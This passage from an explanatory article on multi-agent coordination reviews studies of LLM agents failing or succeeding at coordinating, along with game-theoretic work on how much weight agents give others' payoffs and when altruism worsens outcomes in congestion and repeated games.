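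An announcement can replace a first move if the agent keeps to it. But if everyone announces at once, the announcements can mismatch just as the actions would. In the same experiment, one round of messages hardly helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still got stuck in 87% of runs, down from 90%. With three rounds, agents could see the others' intentions and revise their own, and they never got stuck in 20 runs. About three-quarters of the time, they did what they had announced.

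Communication does not always help in games that are more like the concert example. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) covers the battle of the sexes, another name for Bach or Stravinsky. In English and Arabic, Llama 4 agents often did slightly better without messages. GPT-4o agents also coordinated better without them. The study used fewer runs for this game, and both models are now old.

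Newer models can still fail to read a message in time. In one setting of *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues had agents for different users arrange a shared food order or booking, where one user had a special request. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that finalised it. But that agent had seen the message before doing so only 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. When it had, the group honoured the request in 56% to 68% of cases, compared with 19% to 36% when it had not. The researchers then reran failed episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. For Claude Opus 5, this fixed 73% of the failures, while rerunning them without the check fixed 46%.

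### Conventions and team reasoning

A convention lets agents match their actions without messages. In a version of the dining philosophers problem, Hasan and BusiReddyGari told even-numbered philosophers to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never got stuck in 20 runs. Prompting the agents to reason about what the others would do worked almost as well, with one failure in 20 runs, but they ate less often than under the convention and used more resources.

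When no rule is set, agents may settle on a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea to explain how people coordinate without talking. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions where the aim is to give the same answer as someone else. The models often did as well as people or better, but did worse than people when the natural answer depended on subtle cultural context. Models from the same family gave matching answers more often.

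*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that coordination failures among agents with a common goal will tend to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Aharon and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that better reasoning will help. More reasoning did not help GPT-oss-120B, and its long deliberations often ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option on the list. This rule resembles Kampik and colleagues' fixed order, but Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the lists, so the first option varied.

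Running the same model helps agents when they need to choose matching actions but hurts them when they need to choose different ones. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents that both were running the same model, then had them play a single round without exchanging messages. They scored results from −1 (the worst joint outcome) through 0 (a weak equilibrium) to 1 (the best joint outcome). Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of game. Several small models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions, and one, Gemma 4 e4B, scored −0.88 in the battle of the sexes. A shared design is therefore less of a safeguard than Kampik and colleagues' assumption suggests, unless it includes a rule for dividing up roles.

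The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed an account of coordination called team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?", and then plays its part of the answer. If two people each get 2 when both choose "high", 1 when both choose "low" and nothing otherwise, both matching outcomes are equilibria. The individual question therefore has no definite answer, while the team question has a clear one, "high".

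The lazy procedure is close to team reasoning, because an agent using it finds the best joint action and does its part. Team reasoning explains why that can be sensible, but it requires the agents to agree on what is best for the team. If A adds the agents' utilities and B multiplies them, they end up at different concerts even though both are reasoning as a team.

A convention about which formula to use would close that gap. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which considers how agents might settle on a compromise, suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a possible focal point. Using it, both agents would choose Stravinsky without first having to compare their utilities. But maximizing the sum of utilities could also seem the obvious choice, which makes the Nash solution a weak focal point.

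### Training for unfamiliar partners

Designers can also train agents to cope with partners they have never met. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving. Robots that train together learn to swerve to the same side, but which side is a matter of chance, so robots from different training runs crash half the time.

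In another of their examples, two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Players with common names for the levers can agree on one that gives 1. Without common names, they can only pick one of the nine at random, which gives them about 0.11 on average, while both choosing the tenth lever always gives 0.9. The joint action with the highest shared utility is then the wrong target, because the players cannot coordinate on it. Agents using any of Kampik and colleagues' three procedures would aim for it.

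A training method called other-play randomly relabels the options for each agent, so that agents learn to coordinate without relying on arbitrary names. It improved play with human partners in the card game Hanabi. Treutlein and colleagues show that it can still fail when two plans are tied. Suppose two players try to choose the same one of two levers. They play two rounds and see each other's first choice before making the second. If they match by luck in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Other-play rates these plans equally, so separately trained agents may learn different ones and fail to match in the second round.

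Treutlein and colleagues address this with a shared scoring function that ranks the tied plans, and prove that the result is optimal for their formal version of the problem. They are not satisfied with it, because training agents to work with strangers was supposed to avoid agreeing on an arbitrary rule beforehand. They accept that it may work if a central authority can recommend the rule to everyone, which is roughly the situation in Kampik and colleagues' closed environments. Treutlein and colleagues' examples give all players the same reward, so the method does not settle which concert to choose when players prefer different ones.

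### One agent for everyone

If a single agent chooses for everyone, there are no separate plans to mismatch. In Paliskara and colleagues' study, a single agent did better than the teams, which supports this option, but the study doesn't show that differing formulas caused the gap.

In the clinic setting, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, teams sometimes did worse when they could message each other directly. Opus 5 teams booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced one in 81% of cases without direct messages and 70% with them, probably in part because both kinds of team could read shared patient notes. Missing information was only part of the problem. When information about a patient arrived over several calls, the agent handling a missed patient had all the facts by its last action 57% of the time. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act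 on what other callers reported and book before ending the call raised the teams' success from about 70% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent without those instructions.

The two settings with a shared computing budget or testing queue bear more directly on aggregation. In the testing queue, the single agent merged pairs of software fixes in order of value 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 19% to 49% for teams. In the budget setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of Claude agents with this leader beat the single agent when there were four or eight users. This again suggests that a common ranking helps, although the leader also gave agents someone to follow.

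Paliskara and colleagues did not vary the aggregation function. In both settings, they scored each group by the total value of its finished work, using values that the agents did not see. A team that meant to divide the budget evenly could therefore lose points even when it succeeded. The single agent also saw every user's request, so the comparison changes both the number of agents and what they know. Stastny and colleagues' experiment better isolates the effect of the aggregation function, because its agents knew each other's rewards and differed in the welfare function they maximised.

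## How much weight to give other agents

A lazy agent pursues either its own favourite or the highest shared utility. A designer can blend the two objectives instead. With two agents, each then maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\times \text{own payoff} + \lambda \times \text{the other's payoff},$$

where "payoff" means an agent's utility before any concern for others is added. The weight on others, λ, runs from 0 for a selfish agent, through 1/2 for one that maximises the sum, to 1 for one that cares only about the other.

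At the bottleneck, A values letting B go first at 0.9 + 0.1λ and going first itself at 1 − 0.2λ, so it prefers to yield when its weight λ exceeds 1/3. B prefers to go first when its own λ is below 2/3. If both weights lie between 1/3 and 2/3, there is no conflict of interests because both agents prefer that B go first. If both weights are below 1/3, each agent wants to go first, and if both are above 2/3, each wants to yield.

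The same calculation for the concert, without the ban, gives a much narrower range. A and B share a favourite (Bach together) only if both weights lie between about 0.49 and 0.51. Moderate concern is enough for the agents to agree when one clearly has more at stake, but not when their stakes are nearly equal.

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote a similar formula, in which an agent maximises its own utility plus the other's multiplied by a "coefficient of effective sympathy", equal to λ/(1−λ) in the notation used here. Psychologists later developed a related measure, social value orientation, based on how people choose to divide money with a stranger. They often express it as an angle whose tangent is Edgeworth's coefficient. A λ of 0.4 corresponds to about 34 degrees, and a negative angle describes someone who would pay to make the other worse off.

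### Thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known social dilemma. Two agents each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose the other agent cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 3 whatever λ is, since both agents get 3, and defecting is worth 5(1−λ). Cooperating is at least as good once λ reaches 0.4. If the other agent defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is only 0.2. When both agents have the same weight, this gives three ranges:

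| λ | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.2** | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| **Between 0.2 and 0.4** | Defect | Cooperate | One cooperates and the other defects |
| **Above 0.4** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

In the middle range, each agent wants to do the opposite of the other, as at the bottleneck, and the payoffs don't determine which of them should cooperate. There is also an equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability 5λ − 1. At λ = 0.3, each agent cooperates half the time and gets 2.25 on average, compared with 3 if both cooperated. When λ is above 0.4, cooperation is always best, even for an agent that cares only about the other.

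The thresholds measure two different motives. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses the standard letters *T* for the payoff from defecting alone (5), *R* for mutual cooperation (3), *P* for mutual defection (1) and *S* for cooperating alone (0). It calls a preference for *T* over *R* "greed" and a preference for *P* over *S* "fear". In general, λ must reach

$$\frac{T-R}{T-S} \text{ to overcome greed, and } \frac{P-S}{T-S} \text{ to overcome fear.}$$

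In the shared network connection dilemma, where an agent that floods the line alone gets 4, both thresholds are 0.25, so there is no middle range. Giving the other agent's utility a quarter of the weight in an agent's objective is enough to make that agent send at a moderate rate, whereas the full procedure fails to make it do so.

The weight need not be constant. *Reciprocity in Strategic Settings* (Segal and Sobel, 1999) gives conditions under which a player's preferences amount to a weighted average of both players' payoffs, with a weight that depends on how the opponent behaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that gave a cooperator's payoff a weight above 0.4 and a defector's a weight below 0.2 would do whatever it expected the other agent to do. Between two such agents, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be equilibria.

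### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, turned the question around and asked how much concern a given game requires. They add a multiple α of the total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level of the game is the smallest α at which some joint action with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium. (Strictly, it is the limit of such values, which matters only in contrived games.)

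In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest total, 6. A player that stays with it gets 3 + 6α, and a player that defects gets 5 + 5α because the total falls to 5. Cooperation is stable when

$$3 + 6\alpha \ge 5 + 5\alpha, \quad\text{that is, when } \alpha \ge 2.$$

A shortcut is to divide what the player gains by defecting (2) by what the group loses (1). Apt and Schäfer call this ratio the deviation's "appeal factor", and the deviation with the highest appeal factor sets the level.

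To convert α into λ, note that a player's own payoff now counts 1 + α times and the other's counts α times. The other's share of the objective is therefore

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha},$$

which is 2/5 = 0.4 for α = 2, the same as the threshold against a cooperator.

The level is zero if selfish players already have an equilibrium with the highest total. In Apt and Schäfer's example, the battle of the sexes, the players get 2 and 1 from one meeting, 1 and 2 from the other, and nothing if they don't meet. Both equilibria have the highest total, 3. The bottleneck and the concert game also have a level of zero. In the concert game, going to Bach together is an equilibrium and has the highest total. Even when the level is zero, selfish agents can choose mismatched actions and end up at different concerts.

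In matching pennies, no finite amount is enough. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a unit from the other if the coins match and loses a unit if they differ. Their payoffs always sum to zero, so adding a multiple of the sum to each player's payoff leaves it unchanged, and whatever the coins show, one player would do better by switching.

As α grows without limit, λ only approaches 1/2. At λ = 1/2, both players maximise the total, so any joint action with the highest total is an equilibrium. For two players, an infinite level therefore means that nothing short of equal weight is enough. Apt and Schäfer find an infinite level in Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. At the output that maximises joint profit, a small increase by one firm raises its own profit roughly in proportion to the increase, but lowers joint profit only in proportion to the square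 of the increase, so the ratio of gain to loss has no upper limit. Concern can also do harm in this game because it leaves out the customers, who are not players, and the firms would use it to keep prices high.

Multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same positive number leaves the selfishness level unchanged, but rescaling only one player's payoffs can change it. If B's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are multiplied by 10, the highest total becomes 50, all of which goes to B when B defects and A cooperates. A is willing to cooperate in that case once its λ reaches 1/41, or about 0.02. Setting a weight therefore requires the players' utilities to be comparable, just as adding them does.

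### The self-interest level

Even when mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, an agent that expects the other to defect may still defect. *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses the stricter requirement that cooperation be the better choice whatever the others do. It assumes that selfish agents sign a contract under which each keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest share they can keep while still meeting this requirement.

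With two agents, keeping *s* has the same effect on choices as putting a weight of 1 − *s* on the other agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent needs a weight of at least 0.4 to cooperate with a cooperator and 0.2 to cooperate with a defector, so each agent can keep 0.6. This agrees with the selfishness level only because cooperating with a cooperator requires the larger weight here. If mutual defection paid 2.4 instead of 1, the selfishness level would still be 2, since it does not depend on that payoff. But cooperating with a defector would then require a weight of 0.48, and each agent could keep only 0.52.

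| Game | Selfishness level | Equivalent λ | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0)** | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Same, with 2.4 for mutual defection** | 2 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| **Shared connection (4, 3, 1, 0)** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **Battle of the sexes** | 0 | 0 | – |
| **Matching pennies** | Infinite | 0.5 | – |

The last two games have no self-interest level because they are not social dilemmas.

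Willis and colleagues also object that Apt and Schäfer do not explain where the added reward comes from. In their own scheme, it comes out of the agents' own rewards, which requires a binding agreement and a currency that all the agents value equally. A designer who builds concern for others into an agent's objective needs no contract or payments, but still needs a common unit of value.

The share of its rewards an agent can keep shrinks as the group grows. Suppose an agent gains 1 by defecting, and by cooperating gives the others a total of 3, split equally. Two agents can each keep 3/4 of their rewards, three can keep 3/5, and ten can keep only 1/4. In every case, each agent has to count each of the others one third as much as itself. The share falls because there are more others to count, so large groups are less demanding than they appear from these figures.

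### Why unequal weights can do better

An agent that uses equal weights wastes some of them on agents its actions don't affect. Willis and colleagues show this with three agents in a ring. Defecting earns an agent 1, while cooperating gives 3 to the next agent in the ring and nothing to the third.

Let *t* be the share of the next agent's reward that an agent receives. By defecting, an agent keeps *s* of the extra 1 it earns, and by cooperating, it receives *t* of the 3 that the next agent gains. It cooperates if 3*t* is at least *s*. If each agent splits what it gives away equally between the other two, *t* is (1 − *s*)/2 and *s* can be at most 3/5. If each agent gives only to the agent whose cooperation benefits it, *t* is 1 − *s* and *s* can be as high as 3/4. In a ring of ten, agents could still keep 3/4 this way, compared with 1/4 under equal transfers.

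If transfers are interpreted as concern for others, each agent should give weight to the agents its choices affect, so the weights depend on the game. Unequal transfers don't help if cooperation benefits everyone equally. In a three-agent game with irregular payoffs, unequal transfers raised the share of payoffs that agents could keep from 0.364 to 0.487. Finding the best transfers requires solving a linear program, and the running time roughly tripled with each added agent, from 0.02 seconds for eight agents to 86 seconds for seventeen.

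Unequal weights can also assign roles. In another of Willis and colleagues' games, three agents do best in total if exactly two cooperate. Equal transfers leave the agents in identical positions, so at best all three ways of choosing the defector are stable, and the agents still have to coordinate on one. Unequal transfers make each agent's assigned role its best choice whatever the others do, but the agents must agree beforehand who will defect, and each keeps only 3/11 of its reward.

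None of these calculations considers whether the resulting division is fair. Willis and colleagues leave that for later work and suggest measuring it separately.

### Games played over time

In a game with thousands of moves, nobody can list the payoffs and solve for the threshold. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate it by training agents. Each agent first learns the game alone, then with a growing number of selfish companions. Once the agents have learned to act selfishly, the researchers lower *s* in steps and continue training. Their estimate is the largest *s* at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best they measured.

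They tried this on three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test games for groups of learning agents:

- **Commons Harvest.** Seven agents pick apples, which regrow faster if more are left in a patch and never regrow in an empty one. The estimated level is between 0.29 and 0.33. The group's average reward was 295 when each agent kept 0.33 and 540 when it kept 0.29.
- **Clean Up.** With seven agents in this river-cleaning game, the estimate is between 0.25 and 0.29. After training with shared rewards, one agent in a recorded group had become a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and lived off its share of the others' harvest.
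- **Externality Mushrooms.** Five agents choose between mushrooms that reward the eater, everyone, or everyone else. Sharing rewards did not help. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent gains from eating the kind that rewards everyone. The total was highest with one defector in the group, so the game does not count as a social dilemma by Willis and colleagues' definition.

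At the lower ends of these ranges, a Commons Harvest agent counts each other agent 0.4 times as much as itself, and a Clean Up agent counts each other agent half as much. Agents in both games therefore need substantial concern for others, but less than full impartiality, which for seven agents would mean keeping 1/7, or about 0.14.

The estimates probably overstate how much weight a designer needs to give other agents. They measure the weight needed to break selfish habits, but agents that had only played alone also learned to cooperate at a slightly higher *s*, though more slowly. Willis and colleagues still recommend the lower *s* because it lets agents escape a selfish equilibrium. They used five training runs per setting, and another learning algorithm might give different thresholds.

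In these follow-up runs, agents trained at the estimated level did better than agents that all received the group's average reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that some self-interest makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its own actions led to rewards. Agents that shared rewards still had trouble coordinating. In Commons Harvest, seven of them harvested less in total than one agent working alone.

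### Caring about another agent's whole utility

So far, each agent has cared about the other's payoff. It could instead care about the other's whole utility, which may include concern for the first agent. If B enjoys seeing A happy, then A's enjoyment of a concert pleases B, which pleases A further, and so on. Writing $u$ for payoffs and $U$ for whole utilities,

$$U_A = (1-\lambda)\,u_A + \lambda\,U_B, \qquad U_B = (1-\lambda)\,u_B + \lambda\,U_A.$$

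Substituting the second equation into the first and collecting the terms in $U_A$ gives

$$U_A = \frac{1}{1-\lambda^2}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,u_A + \lambda(1-\lambda)\,u_B\Big] = \frac{u_A + \lambda\,u_B}{1+\lambda}.$$

Each round trip between the agents multiplies the effect by λ², so the total effect is scaled by 1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … = 1/(1−λ²). For λ = 0.4, this factor is about 1.19.

The effective weight on B's payoff is λ/(1+λ), which is smaller than λ. B's utility includes concern for A, so some of the weight A gives to B's utility goes back to A's own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the thresholds rise from 1/5 to 1/4 and from 2/5 to 2/3. The effective weight never exceeds 1/2, however large λ is, so two such agents never both insist on yielding at the bottleneck.

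In *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) solve the version in which the two agents have different weights. They point out that even strong mutual concern does not make the agents fully agree. When both weights are λ, the gap between the agents' utilities is (1−λ)/(1+λ) of the gap between their payoffs, or 43% for λ = 0.4, so it is zero only if the payoffs are equal.

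The drop in effective weight depends on how the equations are written. A contributor to *Taking into account another's preferences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, starts from

$$U_A = u_A + a\,U_B, \qquad U_B = u_B + b\,U_A,$$

in which each agent's own payoff always counts in full. The solution is $U_A = (u_A + a\,u_B)/(1-ab)$. Dividing by a positive constant does not change an agent's choices, so A behaves exactly as if it cared about B's payoff with coefficient *a*, and B's concern for A makes no difference. In the earlier version, B's own payoff made up a smaller part of B's utility the more B cared about A. A designer who writes "care about B's utility with weight 0.4" therefore has to specify the scale of that utility as well.

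### When the equations have a solution

The second pair of equations works only if *ab* is less than 1. Simon and colleagues give the example of two people who each add twice the other's whole utility to their own payoff. Any increase in one person's utility then raises the other's by twice as much, and this feedback grows without end. The equations still have a solution, $U_A = -(u_A + 2u_B)/3$, but in it A's utility falls when either person's payoff rises, so an agent that maximised this utility would try to harm both. If *ab* is exactly 1, the equations have either no solution or infinitely many.

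For larger groups, Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses the theory of matrices with a dominant diagonal to study when a system of interdependent utilities gives each person a unique utility function over allocations. In the additive case with non-negative weights, it is enough that each agent's weights on the others' utilities add up to less than 1, because the feedback between their utilities then shrinks towards zero.

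*Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson, 2019) gives a similar condition for agents who care about their neighbours in a network. A unique solution exists if no weight is negative, each agent's weights (including its weight on itself) add up to 1, and every agent gives its own payoff some weight. Two agents that care only about each other's whole utility violate the last requirement. Their equations reduce to $U_A = U_B$, which is true whatever number the two utilities share, so neither agent has any basis for preferring one concert to another.

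Salehi-Abari and colleagues call concern for neighbours' payoffs "local" empathy and concern for their whole utilities "global" empathy. With global empathy, if one agent cares about a second, who cares about a third, the third agent's payoff also matters to the first. The agents can find these utilities by repeatedly updating their own based on their neighbours' current ones. If every agent gives its own payoff a weight of at least 0.6, each round cuts the largest remaining error to at most 40% of its previous size.

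The choice between the two kinds of empathy can change a group's decision. In Salehi-Abari and colleagues' example, four agents choose among three options, and each agent's payoff is 2 for its favourite, 1 for its second choice and 0 for its last. The group picks the option with the highest total:

| Option | Payoffs only | Local empathy | Global empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | **5** | 3.7 | 2.62 |
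| **b** | 4 | **5.1** | 4.38 |
| **c** | 3 | 3.2 | **5.00** |

(The paper prints 3.3 for option *a* under local empathy, but its own weights give 3.7. Option *b* wins either way.)

Each model selects a different option because adding up empathic utilities gives extra influence to agents whom others care about. Under global empathy, the fourth agent's payoff counts 2.36 times in the total and the second agent's only 0.27 times. Simon and colleagues report a related objection from the decision analysts David Bell and Ralph Keeney, who argued that caring about whole utilities counts the same benefit twice. Simon and colleagues reply that solving the equations together avoids an endless calculation. This answers the mathematical objection, but an empathic agent that adds up everyone's whole utilities would still favour agents who are well liked over those few others care about. A designer who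 objects to this can add up only the payoffs, leaving out the agents' concern for one another.

An analyst also has to find out what the weights are. *Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) infers them from how experts' preferences shift. Each expert compares some options alone, then again after talking to the others. The method searches for all the networks of weights that could explain the second set of answers. A link between two experts is "necessary" if every such network contains it and "possible" if at least one does. Several networks usually fit, so the analyst chooses among them by a further criterion, such as having the fewest links. The method assumes that experts change their answers out of concern for the others' preferences, so it would also treat an expert who simply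 learned something from the discussion as empathic.

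## When more concern for others makes outcomes worse

Giving more weight to others can make outcomes worse in some games, including ones in which selfish and altruistic drivers share the same roads. A designer who is unsure about λ therefore can't assume that a higher value is safer, even though more weight can only help the pair in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

### Congestion games and the price of anarchy

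In a congestion game, many users choose among shared resources, such as roads or servers, and the delay on each resource rises with use. Suppose two roads lead to the same place and the total traffic is 1. One road always takes an hour. The other takes *x* hours if a share *x* of the traffic uses it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, because it is never slower, and each spends an hour. The total travel time would be lowest, at 3/4 of an hour, if half of them used each road.

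The price of anarchy is the total delay at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay. Here it is 4/3, the highest value any network can have when delays rise in a straight line with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of that traffic.

A fully altruistic driver minimises everyone's total delay, counting each other driver as much as itself. On a road with traffic *x* and delay ℓ(*x*), one more driver adds

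$$\ell(x) + x\,\ell'(x),$$

which is the driver's own delay plus the extra delay for those already there. On the second road this comes to 2*x*, so altruists stop joining it once it carries half the traffic. If all drivers are altruistic, they reach the lowest total, and this holds on any network of this kind.

### Half the traffic is altruistic

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, asks what happens if only some of the traffic is altruistic, as with benevolent self-driving cars among human commuters. One of his networks has three parallel roads. Road 1 always takes 2, road 2 takes 2*x*, and road 3 takes 1.01. Half of the drivers can use only roads 1 and 2, and the other half can use all three. (Brown sets road 3 at exactly 1, which allows several equilibria with totals from 1 to 1.5. The slightly longer delay leaves only one.)

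| | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone selfish** | Empty | 50.5% of traffic, delay 1.01 | 49.5%, delay 1.01 | 1.01 |
| **Restricted half altruistic** | 50%, delay 2 | 50%, delay 1 | Empty | 1.5 |

When everyone is selfish, the restricted drivers all use road 2. Once they become altruistic, they also count the delay they cause others. Each adds about 2.02 to the total delay by staying on road 2 but would add only 2 on road 1, so it moves. As altruists leave road 2, selfish drivers from road 3 replace them, and road 2 stays about as busy. The remaining altruists still have a reason to leave, and eventually they all do. Their own delay nearly doubles, while the selfish drivers save 0.01 each.

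Each altruist's calculation would be correct if nobody else reacted. The harm occurs because selfish drivers react by taking the space that the altruists gave up.

Brown proves how bad this can get on series-parallel networks, which consist of roads joined end to end or side by side. If delays are polynomials of degree at most *p* and a share *a* of the traffic is altruistic, the total delay can be at most

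$$1 + p \times \min(a,\, 1-a)$$

times what it would be if everyone were selfish. The worst case is always an even split. With few altruists, there are few drivers to make the sacrifice, and with few selfish drivers, there are few to take up the space. For straight-line delays the maximum is 1.5, as in the example. For delays that grow with the fourth power of traffic, which Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, give as a common choice in traffic models, it is 3.

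Brown's title is based on 1.5 being greater than 4/3. The first figure measures the harm of partial altruism relative to a selfish population, while the second measures the harm of selfishness relative to the optimum. Each figure also comes from the network where that harm is greatest, so the comparison doesn't show that a half-altruistic city would usually have worse traffic than a selfish one.

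### Guarantees that get worse and guarantees that improve

Altruism can also weaken the guarantee when every agent has the same amount of it. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, consider games with a limited number of users, each of whom affects the others noticeably. Each user minimises (1 − α) times its own cost plus α times the total cost, so it counts every other user α times as much as itself. The price of anarchy then depends on the kind of game:

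| Kind of game | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Congestion, straight-line delays** | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| **Same, but each user picks one resource from a common list** | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| **Ten users sharing fixed costs** | 10 | 20 | No limit |

Concern for others can do harm when users share the cost of a service. Suppose ten users share a service that costs 1,000, so each pays 100. Another service would cost only 10 in total, however many people used it. A selfish user switches because its own bill falls from 100 to 10, and the others soon follow. A fully altruistic user stays, because if it left alone, the other nine would still have to pay the 1,000 and the group's total would rise to 1,010. Users are willing to stay once α reaches 0.9, and if they all do, the group pays 1,000 instead of 10.

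These altruists are stuck because each considers only its own move, and the saving requires all ten to move. Agents using Kampik and colleagues' lazy procedure would all pick the cheap service, because they compare joint actions. If a designer gives agents a high weight on others but lets each adjust its action separately, they can still get stuck.

This trap doesn't arise when each user picks a single resource from a common list. If one server is too busy, moving one user to a quieter server lowers the total, so an altruist will make that move. But Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, reports that if users pick one resource each but have different options, the guarantee worsens with altruism just as it does in general congestion games. With different options, one user may have to make room before another can move.

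The rise from 2.5 to 3 compares the worst equilibrium of the worst game for selfish users with the worst equilibrium of the worst game for altruists, which may be a different game. It therefore doesn't predict how altruism would change the outcome of a particular game. Altruism also makes some good outcomes stable that selfish users would abandon. For congestion games with straight-line delays, Chen and colleagues' upper bound on the total delay in the best equilibrium falls from twice the optimum at α = 0 to the optimum at α = 1.

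The harm in a particular network can be much smaller than the worst case. Yi and Wei give an example with five routes in which total travel time rises until the share of altruistic vehicles reaches about 5%. Calculated from their delay functions, the rise is only about 0.1%. The first altruists move to a direct road that takes each of them 4.41 units of time longer. If nobody else changed route, each move would save the other drivers a combined total of at least 4.89 units. After the selfish drivers reroute, the saving is only 4.38, slightly less than the altruist's extra travel time.

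Some bad equilibria are also unlikely to last. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) studies large populations in which everyone chooses between two actions. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff is 20 if all defect, 21 if all cooperate, and about 16 if 47% cooperate. At 47%, a slight change in either direction makes no difference to the average, so altruists have no reason to change what they do. This is therefore an equilibrium, with an average payoff about 20% lower than if all defect. But if slightly more than 47% cooperated, cooperating would raise the average, so altruists would switch to it and the population would move away from the low point. The harm also requires at least 47% of the population to be altruistic, and it cannot arise in games where the average payoff has no such dip.

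### Threats that a caring agent won't carry out

Agents that meet repeatedly can support cooperation by threatening to punish betrayal, but concern for others can make those threats empty. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argues that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish.

Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, give an example whose payoffs are double those of the prisoner's dilemma used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), so the same thresholds apply. The agents repeat the game forever and follow "grim trigger", which means they cooperate until someone defects, then defect in every later round. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much an agent values the next round relative to the current one.

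| λ | Tempted to defect on a cooperator? | Willing to punish a defector? | Grim trigger supports cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Yes | Yes | If δ is at least 0.5 |
| **0.1** | Yes | Yes | If δ is at least 0.43 |
| **0.3** | Yes | No | Never |
| **0.5** | No | No | Always, as no threat is needed |

A little concern for the other agent helps, because it reduces the temptation to defect while the threat of punishment stays credible. But when concern is between 0.2 and 0.4, an agent is still tempted to defect and would rather cooperate with a defector than punish it. Grim trigger then fails no matter how patient the agents are.

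There is no gap if, as altruism rises, agents lose the temptation to defect before they lose the willingness to punish. This happens when an agent gains no more by defecting on a cooperator than it would lose by cooperating with a defector. Cooperation is then possible at every level of altruism if the agents are patient enough. Alger and Weibull's second example, with payoffs of 10, 8, 4 and 0, meets this condition because an agent gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator and would lose 4 by cooperating with a defector.

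A different punishment can also close the gap. Alger and Weibull consider only grim trigger, but at λ = 0.3 there is an equilibrium in which one agent cooperates and the other defects. Suppose the agents agree that whoever defects first must cooperate from then on while the other defects. The offender would get 1.5 (0.3 times the other agent's 5) in every later round instead of 3. Neither agent would want to depart from this arrangement, so the threat is credible. It supports cooperation if δ is at least 0.25, so these agents need less patience than selfish agents do under grim trigger. Moderate altruists can therefore still deter each other in this game if they agree beforehand on a punishment they are willing to carry out.

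*Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao, 2008) lets agents choose how much to give each other, not just whether to cooperate. The result depends on how the cost of giving rises with the amount. If giving an amount *a* costs *a*², a betrayed agent with λ = 0.1 still gives 11% of the ideal amount. If it costs *a*⁴, small gifts cost very little, and the same agent still gives 48%. Betrayal then has little consequence, and cooperation is hardest to sustain at middling levels of altruism. Nakao points to a study of group lending in Thailand that found lower repayment among more altruistic borrowers. That fits the theory, although close-knit groups may also differ from others in other ways.

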